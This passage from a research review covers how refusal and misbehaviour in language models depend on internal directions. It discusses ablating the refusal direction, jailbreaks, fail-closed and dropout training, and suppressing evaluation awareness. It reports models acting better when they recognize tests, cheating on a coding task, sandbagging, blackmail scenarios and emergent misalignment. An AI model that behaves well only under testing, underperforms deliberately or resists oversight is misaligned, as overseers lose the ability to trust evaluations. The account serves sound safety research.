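An edit can work at first and fail after ordinary fine-tuning. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, studied edits written permanently into the weights of five models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. Let d be the refusal direction, with length 1, and let W be a matrix that writes to the residual stream. The edited matrix is

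W′ = W − d(dᵀW)

The row dᵀW determines how much the matrix writes along d for each of its inputs. The edit sets this row to zero, except in two of the models, where the team only weakened it by an amount chosen for each layer.

The edit reduced the average refusal rate on harmful requests from 90% to 6%. Fine-tuning the models on a general instruction dataset, in which only about 0.1% of the answers were refusals, raised the rate to 61%, and the edit lost 69% of its effect on average. After reinforcement learning from human feedback, the refusal rate was still only 7%, and the edit had lost 2% of its effect. The two kinds of training used different data and settings, so these results don't show that reinforcement learning generally preserves such edits better.

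Training left the edits largely in place, restoring only 0.4% of what they had changed along the steering directions, averaged over all the fine-tuned models. The figure was 1% for the refusal edit after supervised fine-tuning, even though most of the behaviour had come back. The weight changes along d were almost perpendicular to the original row, with an average cosine similarity of 0.071. Glass and colleagues infer that training restored the behaviour without reversing the edit.

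These measurements don't rule out that fine-tuning restored the difference between harmful and harmless requests along the same direction, d. Suppose the original row was (100, 1), where the first input is active on every text and the second only on harmful requests, and the edit changes the row to (0, 0). If fine-tuning then produces (0, 1), it restores only 1% of the row's length, and the change has a cosine similarity of 0.01 with the original row. But it fully restores the difference between harmful and harmless requests along d. Training also changed the weights 2.9 times as much along the steering direction as along random directions, which fits this possibility.

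Removing d again from the fine-tuned models would help to show whether a backup restored the refusals. If the models stopped refusing, that would mean their refusals still depended on d. If they kept refusing, they would be using another route, and researchers could then test whether that route existed before fine-tuning. Glass and colleagues didn't run this experiment, so their result shows that a behaviour can return, but not that a backup restored it.

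They also tested an edit that shortened answers, which the training data did little to counteract. It kept 73% of its effect under supervised fine-tuning, which supports their view that edits fade when the training data counteracts them. But SOLAR-10.7B was a clear exception. Its average answer length fell from 127 tokens to 72 after the edit and rose to 128 after fine-tuning, so the content of the data can't be the whole explanation.

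### Recovery from corrupted inputs

Models can also recover from damage to the prompt. If we replace the 6 in "2, 4, 6, 8, 10" with 90, we can still infer from the other numbers that 12 comes next. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (Garg and Beck, 2026), small transformers trained only on clean number sequences often made the right prediction from corrupted ones. The study also covered five pretrained models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, which answered questions containing missing, replaced or misspelled words.

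Garg and Beck traced the recovery by copying activations from the clean run into the corrupted run, one position at a time. In the first layer of their ten-layer model, copying had about 20 times as much effect at the corrupted positions as at the clean ones. By the fourth or fifth layer, it had more effect at the clean positions, and in the late layers almost all of the effect was at the position that makes the prediction. The pretrained models showed the same shift. When recovery failed, the output also responded less linearly to the change in activations caused by the corruption.

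As in self-repair, the model reaches the right answer despite a disturbance, but here the redundancy can lie entirely in the text. The corrupted sequence still contains enough numbers to determine the rule, and every component of the model still works, whereas an ablation removes a component and leaves the text intact. Garg and Beck describe the two phenomena as related but distinct.

In an experiment that comes close to testing for a shared mechanism, removing four, six or all eight heads in a single layer had little effect on accuracy on corrupted sequences, averaged over the layers tested. Recovery therefore doesn't usually depend on the heads of one layer. But other layers may have compensated for the missing heads, so the experiment doesn't show whether recovery needs no particular heads or has backups for the ones it uses. A more direct test would be to corrupt IOI sentences and check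 whether the backup name movers respond as they do when the name movers are missing.

Training can strengthen this kind of recovery. Before fine-tuning, the ten-layer model kept at least 50% accuracy with up to 40% of the positions corrupted. After fine-tuning on half-corrupted sequences, it kept at least 50% accuracy with up to 90% corrupted, and its accuracy on clean sequences hardly changed. The study doesn't show whether such training would also make a model harder to steer.

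### Which failures could consolidation fix?

Consolidation reduces the number of sites on which a behaviour depends. That addresses only some of these failures:

| Why steering fails | Would fewer sites help? |
|---|---|
| Another route maintains a behaviour that steering should suppress | Yes, if the intervention reaches the remaining site |
| The estimate of the direction is poor | Only if training also places the concept on a known direction |
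| The representation is curved or varies between samples | No, because a single site can still have a complicated shape |
| The experimenter steers at the wrong layer | Only by making the right layer easier to find |
| The model reads its own off-topic text and starts over | Probably not, because the text remains available as input |
| Later training teaches the behaviour again | It might slow relearning by removing dormant routes, but couldn't prevent it |

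Learned detection isn't in the table because it has not yet made any model resist steering.

Redundancy is the problem only in the first row, and nobody has measured how often that case occurs. Researchers could test for this by steering against a behaviour, finding the later components that contribute more to it as a result, and holding those components at their unsteered outputs. If the behaviour then weakened further, those components had been compensating, and consolidation could help. If nothing changed, a better vector or layer would be more promising.

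## Does concentrating a safety behaviour create a single point of failure?

Concentrating refusal creates a single point of failure. Several chat models lost most of their refusals when researchers disabled one direction or a small share of the attention heads. Training can make refusal survive such damage with little loss of general ability, though it sometimes leads models to wrongly refuse more requests. It is less clear that the resulting routes to refusal fail independently. Redundancy would also protect a behaviour that overseers want to suppress, such as deception.

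Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in many chat models depended on a single direction in their activations. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, confirmed this in four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters. Removing the direction raised the share of harmful requests that received harmful answers from at most 2.5% to between 60% and 92%. Jailbreak prompts, which are designed to get around refusal, also reduced activity along this direction by up to 83%. An attacker who can only write prompts may therefore exploit the same weak point as one who can edit activations.

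Coalson and Hong call such models fail-open, like an electric lock that opens when the power fails. Refusal in these models involves several directions, but losing one is enough to disable it, whereas a fail-closed model would continue to refuse.

### Spreading refusal over attention heads

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just A Few Attention Heads* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) ranked attention heads by how strongly they wrote along the refusal direction. Disabling 50 of the 1,024 heads in Llama-3-8B, about 5%, led the model to give detailed answers to harmful requests. In Llama-2-7B, a few heads ranked near the top for all 50 harmful prompts tested.

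Their remedy was head-level dropout, which is ordinary dropout applied to whole attention heads. While the model trains on a harmful prompt, each head has a 0.5 chance of being switched off, and the remaining heads' outputs are doubled to keep the expected total the same. This rewards the model for having several heads that can each produce a refusal.

The training data consisted of 256 harmful instructions and a set of harmless ones, with responses from the model itself. Huang and colleagues used no dropout on the harmless instructions and gave them 80% of the weight in the loss, to preserve the model's ordinary behaviour. The table shows the results before and after training:

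| Model | Harmful answers under four jailbreaks | General knowledge score | Harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 38–100% → 0–0.7% | 46.4 → 45.6 | 79.1% → 81.1% |
| Llama-3-8B | 74–100% → 0–1.3% | 65.0 → 63.8 | 62.6% → 60.2% |
| Qwen-7B | 81–100% → 0–2% | 54.2 → 53.2 | 54.3% → 54.2% |
| Qwen2-7B | 75–100% → 0.7–21% | 69.9 → 70.0 | 14.5% → 13.3% |

The harmless requests come from a test designed to make them look harmful, which is why the refusal rates are so high even before training. Across seven tests of ordinary ability, the largest drop was 2.5 percentage points. Harmful answers also increased much more slowly as the researchers disabled more heads.

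These comparisons are with the original models, so they don't separate the effects of dropout and the extra safety training. A similar experiment on neurons suggests that the extra training matters a great deal. In *No Single Neuron of Failure*, Xie, Shi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to refuse while 8,000 neurons that supported refusal were switched off and a random 15% of the others were dropped out. After losing about 3,700 neurons, the original model gave harmful answers to 279 of 313 prompts, and the trained model to 9. But ordinary fine-tuning, and versions with only one of the two disturbances, also reduced the number to between 21 and 38, so most of the improvement didn't require the full method.

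Xie and colleagues also counted how many neurons they had to remove to weaken refusal by a fixed amount. The number rose from 183 to 8,004, almost exactly the number they had switched off in training. The model may have learned only as much redundancy as training required, as some small image classifiers did with dropout. But in a separate test, the model gave only 39 harmful answers even after losing 10,191 neurons, so the limit isn't sharp.

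### Training a model to refuse by another route

Coalson and Hong's method repeatedly removes the refusal routes it has found, which forces the model to learn another. Each round has three steps:

1. Find a direction whose removal disables refusal in the current model, and add it to a list.
2. Remove every direction on the list from the model's activations, at all layers and tokens, while it processes harmful training prompts.
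3. Fine-tune the model to refuse under these conditions. On harmless prompts, leave the activations alone and train the model to keep its original output probabilities.

The researchers ran ten rounds and kept the version that best resisted jailbreaks on a separate set of prompts. They used 5,000 harmful prompts and 4,700 harmless ones.

Removing every direction in the list matters because the model could otherwise represent refusal along an earlier one again. Suppose the list contains (1, 0, 0) and (0.6, 0.8, 0), and the activation is (2, 1, 3). Removing only the newer direction leaves (0.8, −0.6, 3), which still has a component of 0.8 along the older one. Removing both leaves (0, 0, 3), so a new refusal signal has to use the third dimension.

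Ten rounds produced ten directions of unequal strength. To test whether a direction could trigger refusal by itself, Coalson and Hong added it to the activations for harmless prompts. In Llama-3-8B, five of the ten directions brought the share of prompts answered below 80%, and three brought it below 10%. In two Gemma models, four to six directions brought it below 80%, and two brought it below 10%. In Llama-3-8B, only the first five directions were clearly active on harmful prompts. Coalson and Hong suggest that later rounds may have taught the model nonlinear forms of refusal, which a search for directions can't find.

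Their main evidence for independence is that removing all ten directions from the trained Llama-3-8B raised the share of harmful answers only from 0% to 1%. The share rose to 97% in a comparison model, where each training round had removed only the newest direction.

This shows that the first model has at least one route to refusal outside the ten directions. It doesn't show that each of the ten could sustain refusal alone, because that route would have preserved refusal anyway. The test of adding directions doesn't show this either, since several directions could trigger refusal through the same later components. A stricter test would disable the outside route along with the ten directions, then restore the directions one at a time.

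Still, the trained models no longer had an obvious single point of failure. Coalson and Hong tested four of them twice, each time removing one refusal direction found by a different method. The original models had given harmful answers to 44% to 93% of prompts after such a removal. The trained models did so on at most 1.5% of prompts in seven of the eight tests and on 17% in the other.

The method also reduced the average success rate of six jailbreaks across five models from 28.4% to 1.6%. The rate with latent adversarial training was 2.1%, which was not statistically significantly different. The two methods differed more when the researchers removed a refusal direction directly. When they used one of two ways to find that direction, the latent-trained versions of Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B gave harmful answers to 51.5% and 56.5% of prompts, while the fail-closed versions gave none. Resistance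 to jailbreaks is therefore weak evidence of redundancy.

General accuracy fell by at most 0.9 percentage points, but some models became too cautious. On 50 harmless requests that sound harmful, the share answered fell from 72% to 46% in Llama-2-7B and from 100% to 76% in Gemma-2-9B. It fell by 6 and 10 points in two other models and rose by 2 in Qwen2.5-14B. The training data included 200 prompts from the same benchmark, so the drop could be larger on unfamiliar requests. Each training step takes about twice as much computation as ordinary fine-tuning. In the one model where the researchers varied the number of rounds, most of the benefit appeared within six or seven. They didn't test reasoning models.

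### What an extra route is worth

Suppose a behaviour has n routes, any one of which is enough to produce it, and an intervention disables each route independently with probability q. The behaviour disappears only if the intervention disables all of them:

chance of survival = 1 − qⁿ

If each route fails independently with probability q = 0.9, a single route survives 10% of the time, and at least one of three routes survives 27.1% of the time (1 − 0.9³).

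| Chance of disabling each route | 1 route | 3 routes | 5 routes | 10 routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 50% | 87.5% | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 27.1% | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| 0.99 | 1% | 3.0% | 4.9% | 9.6% |

Adding two routes at q = 0.9 nearly triples the chance that refusal survives an attack. The same two routes reduce an overseer's chance of suppressing deception from 90% to 72.9%. Extra routes add much less protection when an intervention almost always disables each one. Someone who can examine the model and try repeatedly may raise q over time.

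Redundant refusal can also increase mistaken refusals, because if any route can trigger a refusal, any route can trigger a mistaken one. If each route wrongly refuses 2% of harmless requests, three independent routes together refuse 5.9% and ten refuse 18.3%. This may help explain why some fail-closed models refused more harmless requests, though the result for Qwen shows that the increase is not inevitable.

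### When the routes fail together

The calculation overstates the benefit if several routes depend on the same input or direction. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) makes the general point with ten safety techniques that each fail 10% of the time. The probability that all ten fail together is 0.0000000001 if their failures are independent, but 0.1 if they are perfectly correlated, in which case nine of the techniques add nothing.

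Real routes may fall between these extremes. Suppose an intervention has a probability c of disabling something that every route needs. Otherwise it disables each route independently, with the probabilities chosen so that any single route still fails 90% of the time:

| Chance of a shared failure (c) | 1 route | 3 routes | 10 routes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 27.1% | 65.1% |
| 0.5 | 10% | 24.4% | 44.6% |
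| 0.8 | 10% | 17.5% | 20.0% |
| 0.9 | 10% | 10% | 10% |

The chance of survival cannexceed 1 − c, however many routes training adds. When c is 0.8, going from three routes to ten adds only 2.5 percentage points, much less than removing the shared weakness would.

In Xie's experiment on Qwen2.5-7B, training the model to spread refusal across neurons protected it well against the removal of neurons, but not against the removal of the refusal direction. With that direction removed, the model gave harmful answers to 289 of 313 prompts, compared with 299 before training, presumably because many neurons still wrote along one direction. In Llama-3.2-3B, the same kind of training reduced the number from 133 to 17, so spreading refusal across neurons can sometimes protect against the loss of a direction too.

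Using different directions doesn't guarantee independence either. Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found distinct directions for eleven kinds of refusal, including refusals of harmful, ambiguous and unsupported requests. Steering along any of them had much the same effect, raising refusals of both harmful and harmless prompts. The choice of direction mainly changed how the model worded its refusals. The directions shared a core of internal features, and removing one direction common to all eleven kinds eliminated 70% to 87% of refusals of harmful prompts across three models.

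Directions at right angles can still depend on each other. Suppose an early layer writes a harm signal along (1, 0), and a later layer reads it and writes a copy along (0, 1). Removing the first direction early in the model also prevents the second signal from appearing. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) reports such interference and proposes a stricter standard, representational independence. Two directions meet it if removing either one leaves the activations' cosine similarity to the other unchanged at every layer examined. The study found several refusal directions that approximately met this standard, so independent routes to refusal are possible.

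Coalson and Hong's results suggest that the five active directions in Llama-3-8B are partly dependent on one another. Each of the three jailbreaks they describe in detail weakened all five. One reduced them by 10% to 15%. The other two reduced the first two directions by 53% to 58% and the rest by 25% to 45%. Some signal always remained, which is what fail-closed training aims for.

The start of the reply may be another shared weak point. When Coalson and Hong made the trained Llama-3-8B continue a reply that had already begun to comply, it gave harmful answers to between 83.5% and 87.5% of prompts. Its refusal routes may all act mainly before or during the first few words, as other work on refusal openings suggests. But three of the other models gave harmful answers to at most 5.5% of prompts in the same test.

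### Redundant safeguards, concentrated hazards

The survival calculation is a reason to build several routes to behaviours that people rely on, such as refusal, and to confine hazards such as deception to one removable site. Fail-closed training can give refusal more routes, and gradient routing can concentrate dangerous knowledge or reward hacking in parts of the model that developers can delete. Both methods let training treat different examples differently, so a developer could in principle use them on the same model. The studies described here don't test that combination or show that training can confine deception to one site.

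Deception is much harder to label than refusal. Coalson and Hong could collect thousands of harmful prompts and find refusals by searching for common phrases, but developers have no similarly easy way to find a model's successful lies. If training confines only the deception that people recognize, subtler kinds may remain elsewhere in the model. Absorption, the tendency of a routed site to learn from unlabelled examples too, might reduce this problem. But the unlabelled examples in the absorption experiments resembled the labelled ones, and undetected deception may not resemble the deception that developers can label.

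Safeguards and harmful behaviours may also use the same internal information. A model that refuses to help with a dangerous virus has to recognize requests about the virus, and a model that avoids misleading people may need to represent what they believe. Deleting this information to prevent a harmful behaviour could therefore weaken the safeguard against it. Keeping several copies to make the safeguard more reliable could let the harmful behaviour continue after one copy is deleted. Developers may be able to separate recognizing a dangerous subject from knowing how to cause harm with it, but the boundary is less obvious for deception.

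Training on ordinary tasks can conflict with safety training. Gao, Quan and colleagues (2026), in *NeuronGuard*, repeatedly identify the neurons that currently carry safety information and train the model to refuse without them. When they also trained a Llama model to classify the sentiment of sentences, the gradients for the two goals conflicted in a large fraction of steps. In those steps, they pick one of the two gradients at random and remove the part that conflicts with the other. For example, if the gradients are (1, 1) and (−1, 0), removing the conflict from the first leaves (0, 1). This can reduce interference, but it doesn't determine where the model stores either behaviour. Training for redundancy could also create backups for behaviours it wasn't meant to protect.

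Redundant safeguards are also harder to correct. If refusal survives the loss of any one component, editing one component can't fix a model that refuses too much. Nguyen and colleagues found signs of this in Gemma-2-9B after ORPO training, which spread refusal fairly evenly across components. The model wrongly refused 31.6% of harmless requests designed to look harmful. Steering the residual stream at several layers reduced these wrongful refusals from 31.2% to 20.4%, but steering a single attention head gave worse results. None of their three training methods produced a model that distributed refusal widely, kept most of its ability and was easy to correct with small edits.

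The results also show that spreading refusal across many components isn't enough to make it robust. Supervised fine-tuning also spread refusal evenly in Gemma, but jailbreak prompts succeeded 44.2% of the time against that version, compared with 3.4% against the version trained with ORPO. Different training data may explain part of the gap, but evidently many components can contribute to refusal and still fail on the same prompt.

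Concentrating a hazard in one site creates its own risk, because a site that lets an overseer suppress deception might also let an attacker amplify it. Deleting the site before release is safer than only switching it off. Deletion may be possible for specialized dangerous knowledge, but not if the same site supports legitimate abilities such as writing fiction or negotiating.

The two halves of the proposal also need different standards of evidence. Researchers can show that a safeguard has a backup by disabling the known routes and finding that the safeguard still works, but to show that a hazard has no backup, they have to search for other routes and find none. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) silences each set of safety neurons it finds in models that process images and text, then searches again, for up to three rounds, but a backup could still exist even if the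 final round found nothing.

Researchers could directly test whether training a model to make refusal redundant also creates backups for a hazardous behaviour. They would need a hazard they can label reliably, such as a deliberately planted form of cheating. They could train one model to make refusal redundant, one to concentrate cheating, one to do both, and one with neither kind of training. They would then remove the known circuits for each behaviour and search all four models for backups. If cheating had more backups in the model trained both ways than in the one trained only to concentrate it, the redundancy training would have affected cheating as well as refusal.

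## Can overseers rely on suppressing a concept inside a model?

Overseers can use suppression to uncover behaviour that an ordinary test misses, but they can't yet treat an unchanged result as proof that nothing is hidden. The main current case is suppressing a model's representation of being tested. Anthropic has changed some models' behaviour this way, but when it checked one of them, much of the model's awareness of being tested remained. Two studies removed directions for other concepts, misalignment and sycophancy, and much of the effect also remained. None of this work establishes whether a backup circuit was responsible.

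### Why developers suppress test awareness

A model that recognizes a safety test may behave better than it would in real use. To check for this before release, developers suppress the recognition during the test and see whether the behaviour changes.

Suppose a model helps with harmful requests 1% of the time when it recognizes a test and 10% of the time when it doesn't. Suppose also that it would never mistake real use for a test:

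| Test prompts the model recognizes | Harmful help in the test |
|---|---|
| 80% (no suppression) | 2.8% |
| 40% (partial suppression) | 6.4% |
| None (complete suppression) | 10% |

Partial suppression reveals the problem but understates it. A developer who wrongly believes the model no longer recognizes tests would take 6.4% as the rate of harmful help in deployment. A backup circuit could hide the problem entirely by letting the model keep recognizing tests. Harmful help might then stay at 2.8% after suppression, as it would in a model that behaves equally well in tests and in deployment.

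An increase in misbehavior can also be misleading, because any vector that disturbs the activations enough might weaken a model's safeguards, whatever concept it represents. Developers therefore repeat the experiment with control vectors unrelated to testing.

### From Sonnet 4.5 to Opus 4.6

In 2025, Anthropic steered Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations to suppress its awareness of being tested, which sometimes made misaligned responses more common. In Claude Opus 4.5, suppression reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but had little effect on misalignment. Anthropic had trained Sonnet 4.5, but not Opus 4.5, on prompts resembling some of the tests, which may explain the difference. But Anthropic steered Opus 4.5 at only one layer, so other layers may have preserved the model's recognition of tests.

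Anthropic steered Claude Opus 4.6 at every layer, according to the model's 2026 system card. It built four vectors, each by subtracting the activations for one set of prompts from those for a contrasting set. Two vectors contrasted system prompts that indicated an evaluation with ones that didn't, one contrasted an AI being tested with an AI having a conversation, and one contrasted a fictional scenario with a real one. The control vectors came from neutral pairs, such as a train arriving at a station and a train leaving it. Anthropic scaled each vector to about a tenth of the length of a typical middle-layer activation before subtracting it, which was roughly the most it could use before the output became strange.

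| Test | Result of suppression |
|---|---|
| Automated audits, in which another model probes for many kinds of misconduct | Moderate increase in misaligned behaviour with the testing–conversation vector, much smaller effects with the other vectors and the controls |
| Research sabotage, framing someone for a crime, blackmail | Misalignment near zero in every condition |
| Helping to deceive a user, sycophancy | Near zero in every condition |
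| Biology questions | No significant change in accuracy |

In the audits, steering with the testing–conversation vector raised the rate of misaligned behaviour above the unsteered rates of Opus 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, but it stayed below the unsteered rate of Sonnet 4.5. Cooperation with human misuse and with harmful system prompts increased most. Self-preservation, power-seeking and unprompted deception of users increased less. The control vectors had much smaller effects, so general disruption is unlikely to explain the increases.

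However, the controls don't establish what the effective vector represents. Anthropic offers two explanations. Opus 4.6 may be more willing to assist misuse in deployment than in tests, in which case suppression revealed hidden behaviour. Or it may recognize misuse partly by checking whether a request is a test, even in deployment, in which case suppression damaged a brittle safeguard. Developers could distinguish these explanations by applying the same vector to replayed requests from real use that the model doesn't treat as tests. If cooperation with misuse rose there too, the vector would be doing more than removing test awareness.

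Anthropic also checked whether the model still represented the blackmail scenario as a test without saying so. For each response, the researchers gave the activations from 50 random tokens to an activation oracle, a model that describes activations in words. They counted a response as aware if any of the 50 descriptions suggested an evaluation. Steering almost eliminated stated awareness and substantially reduced unstated awareness, but unstated awareness was still fairly common. The near-zero blackmail rate therefore doesn't show how the model would behave if it believed the situation was real.

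The remaining awareness could have several causes besides a backup. The steering may have been too weak for some activations, since it subtracts the same amount from all of them. The contrived scenario was also still in the prompt, so the model could keep inferring that this was a test. Some of the remaining awareness may be measurement error. If the oracle wrongly mentioned a test for 1% of tokens, independently, about 40% of responses would count as aware (1 − 0.99⁵⁰). Anthropic's measurements don't distinguish between these explanations. Researchers could first measure the oracle's false alarms by running it on real conversations, then look for components that represent the test more strongly once steering begins.

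### Test awareness in later models

In April 2026, Anthropic again measured and suppressed unspoken awareness of being evaluated, this time in Claude Mythos Preview. *Evaluation Awareness*, a third-party summary, reports that suppression made the model cooperate more with misuse and harmful system prompts, much as in Opus 4.6, but had limited effects on deception, power-seeking and self-preservation.

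The need for such checks has grown since then. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models, and that its internal representations seemed to largely distinguish tests from real use. The company had so far seen only modest effects on behaviour. Two months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) listed as a limitation that evaluation awareness might be more common than the company believed.

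In November, Anthropic used readings of Claude Mythos 5.2's internal activity to score audit transcripts from 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the readings connected test awareness to a concrete choice. Mythos 5.2 reached that score in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports these figures and objects that the company gives little or no estimate of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. The objection matters because the score does not distinguish a model that refuses a harmful request only because it suspects a test from one that notices the test but would have refused anyway.

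A small experiment in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) suggests that the effect can be large. When a line was added to the prompt of a coding task that invited cheating, stating that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agent behaviour, Claude Fable 5.2's cheating rate fell from 34% to 7%. The earlier Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57% to 53%. The result is tentative and comes from a single environment, chosen because a similar change had been the most revealing in earlier work.

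The added line says that there is a test and also hints at what the test measures, and the hint may matter more. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) at OpenAI studied how agents respond to warnings, restrictions and obstacles during long tasks. Telling the agents only that they were in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling them the correct objective or an incorrect one changed their success rates substantially, in opposite directions.

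All six models in the OpenAI study also did worse in tests than in comparable production situations, and the gap was largest in the models that most often stated a wrong objective. Test awareness can therefore make a model look less safe than it is, so suppressing it wouldn't always expose worse behaviour. A vector for "this is a test" might also miss the belief that matters, which is what the model thinks the test is about.

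### A test with a known answer

Nobody knows in advance how a commercial model would behave if it were sure it was deployed. Hua, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, avoided this problem by training a model to behave differently in evaluation and in deployment. They chose a harmless habit, writing type hints, which are notes in Python code that state what kind of value each variable holds.

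The researchers first continued the model's pretraining on two sets of documents. One set described the model as using type hints during evaluation but not during deployment, and the other described it as knowing that a certain cue always means a test. They then used expert iteration, in which a model generates answers and trains on those that show the desired behaviour, to strengthen the use of type hints in evaluation settings. The resulting model wrote type hints more often in evaluation than in deployment.

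Because Hua and colleagues had created this difference, they could check whether suppression had worked. When they steered the model on a prompt containing the evaluation cue, it wrote code as it did in deployment. They had built the steering vector from the original model, before the extra training, so the vector couldn't have been fitted to the type hints. An auditor would usually also have to work without examples of the hidden behaviour.

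This experiment is the best evidence that suppression can recover deployment behaviour. If the trained model had a backup route from the cue to the type hints, that route was too weak to preserve the habit under steering. But the researchers had recently taught the model a narrow rule about a particular cue. A model that learned to recognize tests over long and varied training might rely on many cues and have more ways to act on them. A stricter experiment would teach the same habit through several separate cues and check whether one vector still suppressed it.

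The vectors also don't transfer well between models. Anthropic took the prompts for two of its four Opus 4.6 vectors from Hua and colleagues' work, but neither had the largest effect of the four. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* (2026) tested four strategies from Claude's system cards on Kimi-K2.5, the most test-aware open-weight model in its survey. Only the contrast between fiction and reality transferred, although the contrast between testing and conversation had worked best in Opus 4.6. Steering with the fiction-reality contrast also changed Kimi-K2.5's harmfulness along with its awareness of being tested. Overseers therefore have to validate a vector on the model they are overseeing.

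### Awareness that the model doesn't mention

In the Kimi study, researchers also fine-tuned a model to behave differently in tests. They then split the "test versus deployment" direction into one part that tracked whether the model recognized the situation and another that tracked which action it chose. Steering with an implicit version of the recognition part increased test-like behaviour without a proportional increase in statements about tests. Awareness of a test can therefore influence behaviour without appearing in the text, at least in a model trained to act on it.

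Further experiments combining steering with ablation suggested that stating the awareness reinforces the change in behaviour. If so, suppressing only the statement could weaken that change somewhat, but the recognition could still affect behaviour directly. A fall in stated awareness would then be a poor measure of how completely the intervention has suppressed the concept.

In scenarios that tempted them to misbehave, most open-weight models in the survey almost never mentioned being tested. When models did show awareness of being tested, it depended more on whether the task was plausible than on how realistic the scenario was. Removing instructions that encouraged models to reflect on their own thinking eliminated this awareness, even in capable models. Changing the prompt may therefore sometimes be simpler than steering, though it also changes the test.

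*Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* (2026) separates two kinds of spoken awareness of being tested in Qwen3-32B's reasoning. The model may treat a prompt as a test of its ability to follow instructions or as a test of its boundaries. On FORTRESS, a dataset used to test models' safeguards, the model complied 24 to 46 percentage points more often when it treated the prompt as a test of ability than when it treated it as a test of boundaries. The gap appeared under every steering condition.

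To check that the interpretation caused the difference, the researchers took responses that didn't mention a test and inserted the beginning of a reasoning passage that did. Ten of the 11 insertions moved compliance in the predicted direction.

Equal reductions in awareness can therefore have opposite effects. Suppose a model complies with 80% of harmful requests when it sees a test of ability, 40% when it sees a test of boundaries, and 60% when it sees no test:

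| | Ability test | Boundary test | No test | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No suppression | 40 responses | 40 | 20 | 60% |
| Suppress only the first kind | 0 | 40 | 60 | 52% |
| Suppress only the second kind | 40 | 0 | 60 | 68% |

Both interventions halve test awareness, from 80 responses to 40, but one makes the model look safer and the other more dangerous. If a vector removed equal amounts of both kinds of test awareness, compliance would stay at 60%, even though each kind strongly affects the model's behaviour.

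A small, informal experiment on sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, also found a gap between recognizing a test and acting on it. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was prompted to underperform, and a direction was identified that distinguished evaluation framing from deployment framing. Steering along this direction from one extreme to the other changed accuracy by less than 2 percentage points, no more than expected from 24 random directions. At a later layer, steering changed accuracy by 11 points, which could have been mistaken for a real effect without the random comparison, but the change was the opposite of what was expected and random vectors produced changes as large.

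The null result is only suggestive, because the steering was so weak that it hardly changed the model's output on harmless prompts, and the study covers one small model. The model was also instructed to sandbag, and it could follow that instruction whether or not it recognized a test. The sandbagging could therefore survive suppression even if the model has no backup for test awareness.

### Removing half of a misalignment effect

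Incomplete removal also occurs when the target is the unwanted behaviour itself. Drake and Eberstadt (2026), in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona*, studied emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of harmful data makes it misbehave much more broadly. After they fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on bad medical advice, about 21% of its answers to eight open-ended questions were both coherent and misaligned.

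They then identified a direction associated with the misaligned answers and removed it while the model ran, with 800 answers per condition:

| Removed | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 21.4% |
| The model's own direction, in the most effective band of layers | 9.8% |
| The model's own direction, at every layer | 3.1%, with less coherent answers |
| A random direction | About 22% |

The random control shows that the effect depends on which direction is removed. Removing a misalignment direction taken from a model trained on insecure code didn't have the same effect, so an overseer who used that direction would have concluded that removal doesn't work.

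Part of the remaining 9.8% probably comes from layers outside the band, which can write along the same direction again. The lower rate after removing the direction at every layer fits this, but that rate is hard to interpret because incoherent answers can't count as misaligned. For instance, if only half the answers had stayed coherent, 3.1% of all answers would be 6.2% of the coherent ones.

Other directions are also a likely source of the behaviour that remains after ablation. Drake and Eberstadt's directions for four kinds of harmful training data overlapped only partly. When they kept only the strongest few components of the weight change from medical fine-tuning, part of the misalignment came back, and it rose gradually as they kept more components. The behaviour therefore seems to have been spread over many components before the ablation, which is enough to explain why ablation removed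 it only partly, even without a dormant backup.

Drake and Eberstadt can't rule out a backup, because they didn't look for components that became more important after the removal. They also didn't estimate a new direction from the misaligned answers that remained. A follow-up that does either should use new questions, since they estimated the original directions from answers to the same eight questions they used to measure misalignment.

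Suppressing the direction during training increased misalignment. Steering the 32-billion-parameter model away from the direction while it learned from the medical data raised misalignment from 19.2% to 28.4%, on average over three training runs. In a 7-billion-parameter model, misalignment rose from 24.2% to 49.7%. Steering with random vectors caused no increase. Drake and Eberstadt suggest that training compensates for the steering. If fitting the data requires 3 units along the direction and steering subtracts 2, the model learns to produce 5, and all 5 remain once the steering stops. Under this explanation, the model doesn't need a second route because it can strengthen the first.

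### Sycophancy directions that were sufficient but barely necessary

A direction can be enough to produce a behaviour even if removing it does little. In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) compared three forms of sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users at the expense of accuracy. They used system prompts in 948 social situations to make Gemma-2-9B-it agree out of warmth, to win approval or to avoid conflict. For each form, they subtracted the activations under a neutral prompt from those under the sycophantic prompt and found the main directions of the difference.

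Adding the top eight directions to a neutral run reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. Removing such directions from sycophantic runs had very little effect, with necessity scores of 0.008, 0.063 and 0.012. Jain and colleagues conclude that the model represents sycophancy redundantly.

Redundancy would produce this pattern, as in an OR gate. But the two measurements use different scales. Sufficiency is a share of the change caused by the sycophantic prompt, while

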